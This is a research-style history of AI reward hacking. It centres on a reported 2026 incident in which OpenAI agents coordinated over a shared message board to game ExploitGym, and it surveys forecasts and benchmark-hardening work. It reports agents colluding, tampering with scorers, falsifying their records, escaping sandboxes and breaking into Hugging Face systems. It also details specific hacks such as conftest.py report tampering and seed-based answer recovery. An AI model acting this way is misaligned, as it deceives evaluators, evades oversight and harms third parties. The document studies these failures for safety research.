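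These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which followed six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI chose which dates the three could examine and could remove confidential details from their report, but did not pay them. They had transcripts from about 1,300 agent runs. Most were so long that AI agents did much of the reading. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26.

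### An evaluation with two checks

The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each one gives the agent a real program with a known security flaw, which the agent must turn into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a hidden flag that it should be able to reach only by taking control of the program.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the evaluation in May, also requires a second check. An AI judge reads the record of the run and decides whether the attack used the given flaw or succeeded through "an unrelated shortcut". In the paper's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 came from attacks that did not use the given flaw.

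OpenAI's version of the evaluation left out the judge and checked only the flag. OpenAI also turned off safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the most its models could do. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From a request for help to an attack

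OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared an internal service for installing software. On July 8 an agent concluded its task was impossible, noticed traces of other agents on the shared service, and left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. They soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task.

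The agents could have submitted these flags and passed, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to check how they got them. One agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned" because it thought the judge would find the flag in its record and fail the agent. So the agents spent days looking for ways to make a cheat pass as a genuine solution. Some tried to swap the target program for an easier one, others worked on the scorer or their own records, and one handed out hundreds of assignments.

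On July 11 agents found a way into Hugging Face's systems. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. They reached private data and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure. Many runs stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

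### The part that impossible tasks played

Anthropic had made its impossible tasks on purpose, to measure cheating, while ExploitGym's were a side effect of using real security flaws, some of which can only crash a program. Wang and colleagues write in their paper's limitations that some failures may come from flaws "where success is impossible", but they did not know how many. The benchmark's creators later estimated that 60 to 70 percent of the tasks were solvable with the usual defenses switched off, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post by an analyst who had emailed them. That would leave roughly 270 to 360 impossible tasks.

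In its technical report, OpenAI counts 198 tasks, or 22 percent, that none of its models had ever solved. Yet 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Dividing each share by the number of tasks in its group gives

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved.

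Every impossible task should be among the 198, but the creators estimate that there are more impossible tasks than that. The missing judge may explain the difference. OpenAI's version accepted a flag however the agent got it, so a model could "solve" an impossible task by attacking a different flaw. The estimate could also be too high.

Not every agent cheated when given an impossible task. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both often stopped early after judging a flaw unusable. OpenAI's research model rarely gave up. Its agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, but most never did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so if it spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 4,000 had one of the unsolved tasks.

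### What the attackers were looking for

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the attacking agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

They had an AI model tag the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' runs. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

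These percentages are weak evidence. The investigators did not have time to check the tags in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that produced them, had taken part in the attack. The two motives also overlap, since a record of another agent's run might contain a solution, clues about the scorer, or both.

The circumstances are better evidence. The agents already had the flags, and many were confident that their own task had no genuine solution to steal. They thought they still needed a way past the judge. OpenAI accepts part of this in its shorter account, where it explains that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer.

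The judge therefore influenced the cheating even though OpenAI never installed it. Agents that knew only about the flag check would have had little reason to continue.

### The signs from May to July

Agents had been leaving each other messages for two months before the attack, at first during training. OpenAI gives the following sequence:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did at the time |
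|---|---|---|
| May 8 | One agent could not reach files that its task required, and tried to get internet access | No response reported |
| May 12–13 | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and others began leaving notes too | No response reported |
| Late May | Some reached the internet, partly with help from the message board | An internal team saw an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access |
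| June 26–27 | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the shared service | Staff traced an alert to the evaluation and its message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–5 | Their heavy traffic made the service fail | Staff found the break-in and took the service offline |
| July 6–7 | – | OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter controls and resumed the evaluations |

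The agents had a new message board by July 8. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the messages in early July and took away the agents' ability to post. According to OpenAI's later account, however, rebuilding the service erased the old board only as a side effect, because the leaders handling the July incident did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, although the staff who dealt with the June 27 alert knew about it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

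Training had also rewarded some of this behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it exactly and received a high reward. OpenAI reviewed its training records after the attack and found that cheating of this kind had become more common during the training that produced the research model, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had risen sharply. OpenAI illustrated these messages with an invented example in which an agent gives its answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19.

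OpenAI thinks the habit came from legitimate training. It teaches its models to divide work with other agents through an official tool, and some apparently learned to look for partners when they did not have the tool.

### Six elements, graded separately

Some parts of the incident had already been described many times, though others apparently had not been described at all. The table grades each part by what was public before the evaluations resumed on July 7. The last column covers what OpenAI's records contained by then, whether or not anyone had noticed it.

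| Element | Grade | Already in OpenAI's records? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers by another route | guarded against | yes |
| Tampering with a scorer | specific behavior | yes |
| Leaving a sandbox | guarded against | yes |
| Cooperation between separate agents | category | yes |
| Sacrificing one's own run for the group | not named | none reported |
| Harm to a third party | category | unauthorized use of accounts |

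In 2024, MLE-bench banned agents from looking up other people's solutions. Wang and colleagues blocked most internet access, partly to prevent "potential reward hacking through web search", and told their judge to reject copies of known public attacks. OpenAI also restricted internet access, but the restriction failed, and OpenAI's evaluation had no such judge.

In 2024, Denison and colleagues reported that a language model had edited its own reward code, and in 2025 o3 replaced METR's evaluator. The agents of July 2026 had a harder problem because they could not see the scorer, and they were wrong about how it worked.

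In 2013, Weimer recommended isolation for program-repair tools. In May 2026, METR reported that agents at AI companies had broken out of sandboxes. OpenAI had built its test environment to prevent unauthorized connections to the outside, so sandbox escape also counts as "guarded against".

Researchers had worried for years that AI systems might collude. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research used one copy of a model to check another copy's code for sabotage, and tested ways to stop the two from colluding. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), by Motwani and colleagues, examined whether agents could hide messages to each other in ordinary text. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, listed collusion as one of three main ways groups of AI systems can fail. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy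 for managing severe risks, mentioned collusion with oversight models.

None of these documents describes agents on unrelated tasks finding each other by accident and cooperating to cheat a test. The closest incident in the older collections is from GenProg, where one program deleted the target files, which gave every program in its generation a perfect score, but those programs exchanged no messages and had no plan. The public grade is therefore only "category".

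OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, but a shared service let every agent leave messages for the others. The risks that OpenAI names for these controls all concern connections to the outside world, which suggests that the sandboxes were not meant to prevent cooperation. OpenAI began work on rules for reporting unauthorized coordination between agents only after the attack.

**Sacrifice.** Some agents ended or endangered their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer behaved. No earlier document covered in this history predicted this. The usual explanation of reward hacking doesn't predict it either, because these agents gave up their own scores.

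Their reasoning suggests that the price often seemed low. Suppose an agent has a chance p of still passing its own task, and that by giving up it can raise the chance of each of n other agents by d. If it cares only about its own score, it should never give up. If it values every agent's score equally, it should give up whenever

n × d > p.

With p = 0.02, n = 300 and d = 0.001, the left side is 0.3, fifteen times the right. A "poisoned" agent would put its p close to zero. One such agent had a very large budget left, but reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed to go ahead after others urged it to. The agent that first proposed this kind of experiment made a similar calculation but backed out because it thought the risk to its own task was too high. Neither calculation explains why the agents cared about each other's scores. A plausible reason is that OpenAI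 trained them in teamwork, but the investigators did not examine the training.

**Harm to a third party.** *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had listed harmful side effects as a separate research problem in 2016. GenProg's spam had also bothered an outside company, Amazon. Wang and colleagues discussed the danger of AI-driven hacking, but they had in mind people using the models to attack others. OpenAI had a closer precedent in its own records. In May, agents in training had used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission, at least one of them while looking for a file its task required.

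### Expected by some, surprising to others

In OpenAI's first public judgment, a spokesperson called this "an unprecedented incident" (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's technical report described reward hacking as a long-standing problem and linked to the company's 2016 post about the CoastRunners boat. It also attributed the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

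By July 7 that combination was expected, or should have been. The ExploitGym paper had warned about impossible tasks in May, and two of its co-authors worked at OpenAI. One of them, Eric Wallace, later helped present the incident at the Black Hat security conference. SC Media (2026) reports that the speakers there described a similar internal incident that had happened only days before the attack. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and its staff had linked a message board to an ExploitGym run on June 27. The attack on another company and the scale of the cooperation can fairly be called unexpected, since nothing in OpenAI's published records from before July comes close to either.

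OpenAI had seen a related problem in a model trained for long-running tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that internal use revealed "novel failures" that existing tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access to the model. The model often looked for a way around the limits of its sandbox, where earlier models had stopped. The post came out on July 20, a week after the attack ended, so it does not count as a prior list.

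Cotra had studied the risks of advanced AI for years and had published predictions about them in 2022. After the investigation, she listed five things she had been wrong about when it began:

- She had expected a few agents that escaped separately, or several started by a single agent, and found about 1,200 separate ones.
- She had thought that reports of agents "leaving notes" might be garbled, and found several working message boards.
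- She had assumed that the agents wanted to steal answers.
- She had not expected them to risk their own tasks for one another.
- She had not expected sophisticated attempts to falsify their own records. The investigators found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them apparently small tests.

These mistakes were about an event that had already happened, which in one way makes them more telling than failed forecasts. Cotra knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face while taking a test, which no forecaster could have known in advance, but she was still wrong about how and why they did it. She considered the incident far more severe than any earlier public case of AI misbehavior.

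The hacking itself surprised some experts less. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* argues that the attack required no more skill than the best models were already known to have.

Some readers who commented on Cotra's list were not surprised by the rest either. One wrote that the incident had not surprised them and wondered why it hadn't. Another suggested a simpler explanation, that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all help a system that is trying very hard to finish a task. That explanation fits most of what the agents did, but it does not easily explain why some gave up their own runs. Neither reader pointed to a prediction made before July.

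## Whether anyone forecast that language models would cheat knowingly

Four years before she investigated OpenAI's agents, Ajeya Cotra published the clearest early prediction that AI systems would cheat while knowing that people did not want them to. Older examples of reward hacking offered little precedent for this. As METR pointed out in 2025, the boat in CoastRunners could not have known that it was reward hacking, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. Newer models can explain which behavior is undesirable and why, and claim that they would never do it, but some do it anyway. For example, o3 cheated after producing a plan that it could identify as contrary to the user's intention.

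In this section, a model cheats "knowingly" if it can correctly state that an act is not what the user wants and does it anyway. This doesn't require consciousness or malice.

### Cotra's "training game"

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research on a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate what people do. Magma then uses reinforcement learning on a wide variety of tasks, including writing software, where the rewards depend on how fast the code runs, whether a compiler or a reviewer finds bugs, and what human judges think of the style. Cotra notes that the judges might leave some rewards entirely to an automatic score.

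She argued that a model capable of research would understand how its developers trained it, including the mistakes its judges tend to make. On some tasks, a dishonest answer would therefore earn more than an honest one. Suppose there are 1,000 training tasks, each worth one point, and 20 of them have a flaw that rewards the wrong behavior. A model that always does what people intended earns 980 points, while one that does so only on the 980 sound tasks and exploits the flaws in the other 20 earns 1,000. If the developers fix all 20 flaws, the two models tie, so the scores still don't favor the honest one.

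Cotra called the second strategy "playing the training game". She predicted that "Alex will knowingly violate human intent in order to increase reward." She thought the models of 2022 weren't creative enough, and didn't understand their own situation well enough, to do this.

Some of her scenario closely matches what testers saw three years later, and some of it does not:

| Cotra's scenario | The cases of early and mid-2025 |
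|---|---|
| The model understands what people want and violates it for a higher score | o3 did this on METR's tasks |
| It mostly exploits the errors of human judges | The reported hacks mostly exploited tests and scoring code |
| It appears safe in everyday use and passes every safety test | Testers caught models cheating, and many users complained about it |
| It edits its own reward after deployment, as it gains power over people | o3 altered scoring code during ordinary tests |

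The third row shows the most serious mismatch. Cotra expected developers to remove the misbehavior they could see, leaving a model that cheated only where nobody would notice. The cheating of 2025 was often crude, and o3 described some of it in comments in its code. But Cotra was describing the end of a long training process, and she allowed for earlier "warning signs" that developers would train away.

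She therefore explicitly predicted that models would cheat knowingly, but the coding hacks themselves were only "named as a category". Her essay does not mention a model returning the answers that tests expect or stopping the tests from running.

### Other warnings before September 2024

*What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, is older and more general. It describes two ways that AI could go badly for society. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, than goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. People notice the problem and improve the measures for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for them to correct.

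The second danger is a system that understands the world well and seeks influence. It would perform well in training because a good score would help it gain influence. Christiano thought it "very plausible" that developers would encounter such systems by default, but wrote that he did not know how often.

The first part of Christiano's essay resembles the repeated repairs to KernelBench and other benchmarks, but it doesn't require a system that knows it is cheating. The second part does involve a system that understands what it is doing, but that system's motive is influence, and there is no evidence that o3 had that motive. At most, the essay described the general category of the later behavior. Christiano gave no dates, did not discuss coding agents, and wrote that the concern about influence "doesn't rest on a detailed story about modern ML training".

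Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, came closer. They described "situationally-aware reward hacking", in which a model uses its knowledge of how people train and supervise it to find flaws in their feedback. Such a model could behave well most of the time and exploit a flaw only when it predicted that nobody would notice. As a precursor, they cited Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped replicating when they recognized the test environment.

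Ngo and colleagues also predicted that early cases might be crude and easy to detect. They expected developers to penalize the cases they caught, and then to find it hard to tell whether later models behaved better or had learned to cheat more subtly.

The cases so far fit this fairly well. In April 2025 a researcher commented on a forum post that current models would probably admit to reward hacking if pressed. A year later, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reported that AI systems working on very difficult, long-running tasks quite often cheated without making this clear in their output. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents were trying to falsify their own records. None of this establishes that penalties caused the change, and a model can also fail to mention a cheat through carelessness.

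Their examples were less accurate. They wrote that a model rewarded for scientific discoveries might falsify its data, and that one rewarded for trading might manipulate the market. For software, they imagined a model that designed addictive interfaces or biased user feedback. They did not consider the simpler possibility that a model would tamper with its unit tests.

No document in this history from before September 2024 predicts that reinforcement learning on coding tasks would bring reward hacking back in models that had learned to follow instructions. Denison and colleagues' June 2024 experiment on reward tampering comes closest, but they designed its tasks to be gameable and did not forecast what ordinary training would produce.

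### The expectation that models would do as asked

Before 2025, one could reasonably expect a model that understood an instruction to usually follow it. Cotra had met people who thought honesty or obedience was an especially simple and natural strategy, which training would tend to find even if cheating received slightly more reward. Other researchers told her that developers could continue to find unintended behavior and train it out. She rejected both arguments, so the people who held them might have put them more strongly than she did.

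Good evidence supported the optimistic view. Training a model to follow instructions on some tasks makes it follow instructions on many others. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, later called this the alignment result he was "most thankful" for.

METR's findings are evidence against the strong version of the view, that understanding what the user wants is enough to make a model behave as intended. They do not refute the weaker version, that further training can make models do so. METR thought more varied training of this kind might be enough, and the low cheating rates of OpenAI's newest models in late 2026 give the weaker version some support.

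### What Turner denied

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued against the claim that reinforcement learning would produce agents that care mainly about the reward signal itself. Readers often mistake this for a broader prediction that reward hacking would not happen.

In one of Turner's examples, a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to that. The agent may later work out that the button changes how it behaves, but Turner saw no reason for it to seize the button and press it, because it had never been rewarded for thinking about the button. He compared this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main goal.

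In the sorting task from the beginning of this history, an agent could get a high reward in three ways:

1. It could write a function that sorts any list.
2. It could return the three lists that the tests expect.
3. It could leave the tests failing and overwrite the number that the training program stores as its reward.

Turner's argument is mainly about the third. An agent that hard-codes answers, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, may have learned to make tests pass without having the stored number as a goal.

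The confusion was partly understandable. Turner had defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers "reward but no task completion" to "task completion but no reward". If the task is to sort lists, hard-coding the three lists looks like getting reward without completing the task. But a reward optimizer would also have to turn down a chance to complete the task without reward, and nobody tested for that in any of the cases in this history. Turner also acknowledged in 2022 that he had not yet analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model, which is how developers trained all the models that cheated in 2025.

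Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, replied to the criticism after the cases of 2025. He argued that nearly all of those cases were "specification gaming", meaning unintended ways to satisfy a task, and that his essay had never been about that. He cited an experiment by Denison and colleagues as evidence that models rarely tamper with the reward itself. By his count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

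Turner withdrew his 2022 argument that an agent would form other goals long before it learned what reward was. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Partly for this reason, he now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one.

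The two kinds of hack are sometimes hard to tell apart. In the comments on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, the forum version of Turner's reply, one reader asked about a model that overwrote a timer to always return zero. Overwriting the timer directly changes the number being minimized, so it could be reward optimization. Another reader preferred to treat the timer as an input to the reward, like a camera, which would make the hack specification gaming.

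A third commenter thought that o3's goal was to "solve the task", and that its idea of the task was closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. On this view, o3 would tamper with tests but probably not seize control of its reward signal. OpenAI and Apollo Research later found that o3 favored what a grader would reward over what the user wanted, which fits this view.

Others reject Turner's argument more broadly. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the dispute, the writer Gwern argued that many kinds of reinforcement learning do produce agents that aim at reward. But neither position settles whether a model will hard-code test answers, because an agent might do that whether or not it aims at reward.

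### Whether a general warning counts as a forecast

A search of forecasting sites, surveys and published scenarios from before September 2024 found no dated forecast that gave a probability of language models knowingly cheating on their tasks. Cotra gave some probabilities in 2022, but for other events, such as more than a 5 percent chance that AI capable of transforming the world would arrive within ten years.

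Turner's reply made a more testable prediction, because he listed the conditions under which he would be wrong about reward optimizers. A published result would have to show a model choosing reward over completing the task more than 70 percent of the time, in varied settings, after ordinary training and without instructions to maximize reward. The model would also have to try to influence the reward signal.

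A forecaster in 2022 could have written a similar forecast about models cheating knowingly. For example, it could have said that by the end of 2025, a publicly available language model would tamper with the code that scored it in at least a tenth of its runs on some software task, and would say when asked that the user did not want this. METR's work on o3 would have shown that forecast to be correct.

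Without such conditions, a warning can fit almost any outcome. Cotra saw this problem in her own argument. If testers stopped finding bad behavior, she wrote, optimists would conclude that safety training worked, while pessimists could conclude that the models had learned to anticipate the tests. She thought the two sides might cite the same evidence for years.

Some invented numbers show when an observation should count. Suppose Cotra's view made it 60 percent likely that testers would catch a model cheating knowingly by 2025, and the optimistic view made it 20 percent likely. Catching one would then favor Cotra's view by

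60 / 20 = 3 to 1.

Catching no cheating would favor the optimists by 80 / 40, or 2 to 1. But nobody wrote down such numbers in advance. A supporter of Cotra's view who takes the cheating of 2025 as confirmation should also accept that catching none would have counted against it, at least a little.

She described an experiment that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, predict that it will not use that ability even though training rewards it, and be right repeatedly in different domains. EleutherAI had difficulty getting Qwen models to learn reward hacking, which is roughly this kind of result. It would not have met her standard, because the researchers had expected the opposite and other models learned more readily.

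A defender of the general warnings can also reply that developers did not need a precise forecast to take precautions. If a precaution takes c days of work and prevents a loss of L days, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is greater than c / L. For example, if moving an agent's code into a separate process takes two days, and a hack that invalidates the results would waste 100 days of work, the move is worthwhile when the chance of such a hack is above 2 percent.

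This is a good argument that developers should have done more, especially since several of the defenses required few resources. It does much less to show that the warnings were good forecasts, because a precaution that is worthwhile when the chance of harm is 2 percent is worthwhile even if the warning is probably wrong.

OpenAI made a more specific prediction in March 2025. *CoT Monitoring*, its paper on the training run in which a model skipped its tests, said that greater capability was unlikely to solve reward hacking and "may exacerbate the problem". The prediction came after that run but before the release of o3. Later results are mixed. METR detected unusually frequent cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's still newer models cheated very little in Gray Swan's test.

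### Why deliberate cheating appeared when it did

By late April 2025 there were enough cases for people to look for a common cause. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) argued that earlier systems had usually found their hacks by trying things at random, whereas recent models often reasoned about how people would evaluate them.

One of its examples is hard to explain as an accident. METR asked o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. After several failed attempts, the model rewrote the script to copy the finished reference model and add a little random noise to its weights. The copy would have worked without the noise, which only made it look as if training had produced it.

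The post offered two main explanations. The first was that developers had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, which rewards persistence, unusual solutions and attention to how the work is scored. These traits help with both honest tasks and cheating. If some training tasks had faulty scoring, the models would also have been rewarded for cheating. The second was that models before 2024 could not have carried out many of these hacks even if they had tried.

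Nearly all the post's examples came from models trained with extensive reinforcement learning, which fits the first explanation. In an experiment by Palisade, for instance, the models that sometimes replaced their chess opponent or overwrote the board were o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models. But such models were also among the most capable of their time, so these examples cannot separate the two causes. The post proposed comparing reasoning models with the models they were trained from.

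*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026), another forum post, questions whether models cheat only because they were trained on flawed rewards. It distinguishes exploiting a flawed reward during training from "task gaming", which is cheating on a task that someone has described to the model. METR observed task gaming and inferred that o3 had learned it from flawed rewards. The post considers that plausible but not proven, because training on sound tasks could also make a model so persistent that it cheats when it can't solve a task.

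This affects how much credit the early warnings deserve. Cotra and Ngo et al. both reasoned from flaws in the feedback that developers give during training. If persistence alone can produce knowing cheating, they predicted the behavior but identified only part of its cause. In that case, a developer who fixed every flawed reward might still end up with a model that cheats.

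## Whether lists of known hacks catch new ones

If fixing flawed rewards is not enough, developers can still block individual hacks that somebody has described. By 2026 there were many such descriptions, from KernelBench's growing list of false speedups to taxonomies covering whole fields, and researchers had begun to test what these lists are useful for. A new hack may exploit a known kind of flaw in a place nobody had checked, or a kind of flaw nobody had described. The lists worked well for finding known kinds of flaw in new places, but the evidence that they help with undescribed kinds is much weaker.

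### Searching benchmarks for known flaws

BenchJack, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, looks for ways to cheat on a benchmark before any agent takes it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built it from past incidents, including those on METR's tasks, KernelBench and SWE-bench. They sorted the flaws behind these incidents into eight classes:

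- The agent and the scoring code share an environment.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The scoring code runs text from the agent as if it were code.
- An AI judge may follow instructions hidden in the agent's output.
- The scorer accepts loose text matches.
- The scoring logic has gaps, such as treating an error as a pass.
- The scorer trusts results that the agent could have written.
- The agent has permissions it does not need.

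BenchJack uses a coding agent that maps how the benchmark works, checks for each of the eight classes, and then writes a script meant to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The script must run the benchmark in the official way and may not change the scoring code beforehand.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them. On the tenth, AgentBench, its script passed 300 of 903 tasks.

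All 219 flaws belong to the eight classes, which was almost inevitable because BenchJack's instructions cover only those classes. The flaws were of known kinds, and some of the hacks that exploited them closely resembled earlier ones. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack used a conftest.py file to change the test report, a hack that Anthropic had listed six months earlier. On AgentBench, it replaced the function that compares answers with one that always returns "true", much as o3 had replaced METR's evaluator.

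Other exploits were new in their details. MLE-bench had rules against copying and kept its test answers in a protected folder, but it had used a fixed random seed to split them from the public Kaggle data. BenchJack downloaded the original data, repeated the split and recovered the answers for 74 of the 75 competitions. This seems to break BenchJack's own rule against downloading files to cheat. The phrase "the agent can reach the answers" covers this exploit, but a person reading it would not necessarily think of the random seed.

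Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, it found new ones. Only four of the repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. Three rounds of searching and repair brought that share below 10 percent on four of the better-designed benchmarks, including two where BenchJack could no longer find any exploits.

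This kind of audit also shows only which hacks a benchmark allows. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that one has to read the records of real runs to learn which hacks agents used and which scores those hacks affected.

### Attacks with and without a list

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) compared attackers that had a list of known hacks with attackers that did not. The researchers started with 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench and moved the scoring code into its own sandbox, which received only the agent's output files. A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then repeatedly attacked the scoring code and repaired each weakness it found, for up to 15 rounds. The system accepted a repair only if honest solutions still passed.

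Stronger models then tried to cheat on the tasks. Some attempts had no help, some had a collection of publicly documented exploits, and some had the scoring code to read. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 5:

| Help for the attacker | Original tasks | Separate sandbox | After repeated repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The scoring code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

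The list of known exploits helped attackers on the original tasks. Once the scoring code had its own sandbox, attackers with the list did worse than attackers with no help, probably because they spent their effort on hacks that no longer worked. Zeng and colleagues found the same reversal in the other two models they tested.

A developer who tried only known exploits on the repaired tasks would therefore conclude that about 5 percent of attacks succeed. The 63 percent in the bottom row is a pessimistic figure because agents usually can't read the scoring code, although o3 could on RE-Bench. All the attackers were also told to cheat, so none of these rates measures how often agents would cheat on their own.

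Repeated searching worked better than a single repair. When the system collected up to 15 successful attacks and fixed them all at once, with the same checks on honest solutions, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3 percent of attempts with the scoring code.

In later rounds on one task, a bug in the astronomy software Astropy, for example, the attacker disabled a function that the tests used for comparisons. After the system wrote its own comparison function, the attacker overwrote it in the calling program. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests and exited early. Each attack was new to that task, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and the model in OpenAI's training run had all done something similar by the spring of 2025.

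Searches that start without a list also mostly find familiar kinds of hack. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) told agents to find any shortcut they could on 1,860 command-line tasks, and collected 3,632 successful hacks on 331 tasks from more than 40,000 attempts. (Zeng and colleagues' audit gives the same number of hacks but 409 tasks.) One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like the display program, or by replacing the command that reports resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. BenchJack's eight classes cover all three hacks, since in each case the scorer relied on something the agent could fake. But a developer who had blocked one would still have been exposed to the other two.

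### Warnings that do not name the hack

Developers can also put a list into an agent's instructions. The difficulty is that they can name only the hacks they know about, so it matters whether a general warning prevents the rest. Efroni and two co-authors tested this in August 2026 with *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*:

1. They took the 89 tasks in a revised version of Terminal-Bench.
2. To each task they added a folder named "admin" containing the reference solution and the tests, as if somebody had left them there by mistake.
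3. They set alarms that record any access to those files.
4. They ran five agents on every task with five versions of the instructions, for 2,225 runs in all.
5. After each run, a script checked the alarms and counted any access as a hack.

The method needs no human or AI judge. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had introduced it three months earlier with text-based games.

| Agent's model | No warning | "There may be a vulnerability" | "There may be an information leak" | Ban on solution and test files | Ban on reading "admin" |
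|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For the models other than Gemini, the general warning cut the combined hacking rate from 33 to 18 percent. A vague hint about the type of hack cut it to 4 percent, and naming the files cut it to about 1 percent. Only the two explicit bans had much effect on Gemini. Its higher rate under the general warning could be due to chance.

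A very specific ban can leave gaps. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of "admin", but it ran the solution script, reasoning that running a file is different from reading it.

The rates without a warning are harder to interpret because the folder's note explains what the files are for but does not forbid reading them. In one of these runs, Opus 5 read the tests, told the user, and offered to redo the work without them. The alarms also can't distinguish an agent that copies the solution from one that opens the file during a broad search. But they miss every hack that does not involve the folder, so the researchers call the rates a lower bound.

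The experiment also leaves out the situation that developers most often face, in which the instructions name one hack but the task contains a different one. It therefore does not show whether a ban on editing tests, for example, makes an agent more or less likely to read a leaked solution.

Results from two other benchmarks suggest that a model's rate of one kind of hack is a poor predictor of its rate of another. The researchers ran four of the models on both. All four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* but on no more than 2 percent in *EvilGenie*. GLM-5.2, which read the planted files most often of the four, cheated least on *ImpossibleBench*.

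### Predicting which hacks training will reinforce

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. It might therefore be possible to predict which hacks a model will learn from how often they appear before training. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this in a deliberately simple setting. The company, which provides tools for training models, trained a small language model on writing tasks and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. In most of the experiments, the reward was

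(1 − w) × (score on the writing task) + w × (1 if the word appears, otherwise 0),

where w is the weight of the hidden reward. Nobody told the model about the word.

In the experiment on frequency, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest. The researchers measured how often each word appeared before training and how many training steps passed before it appeared in half of the stories:

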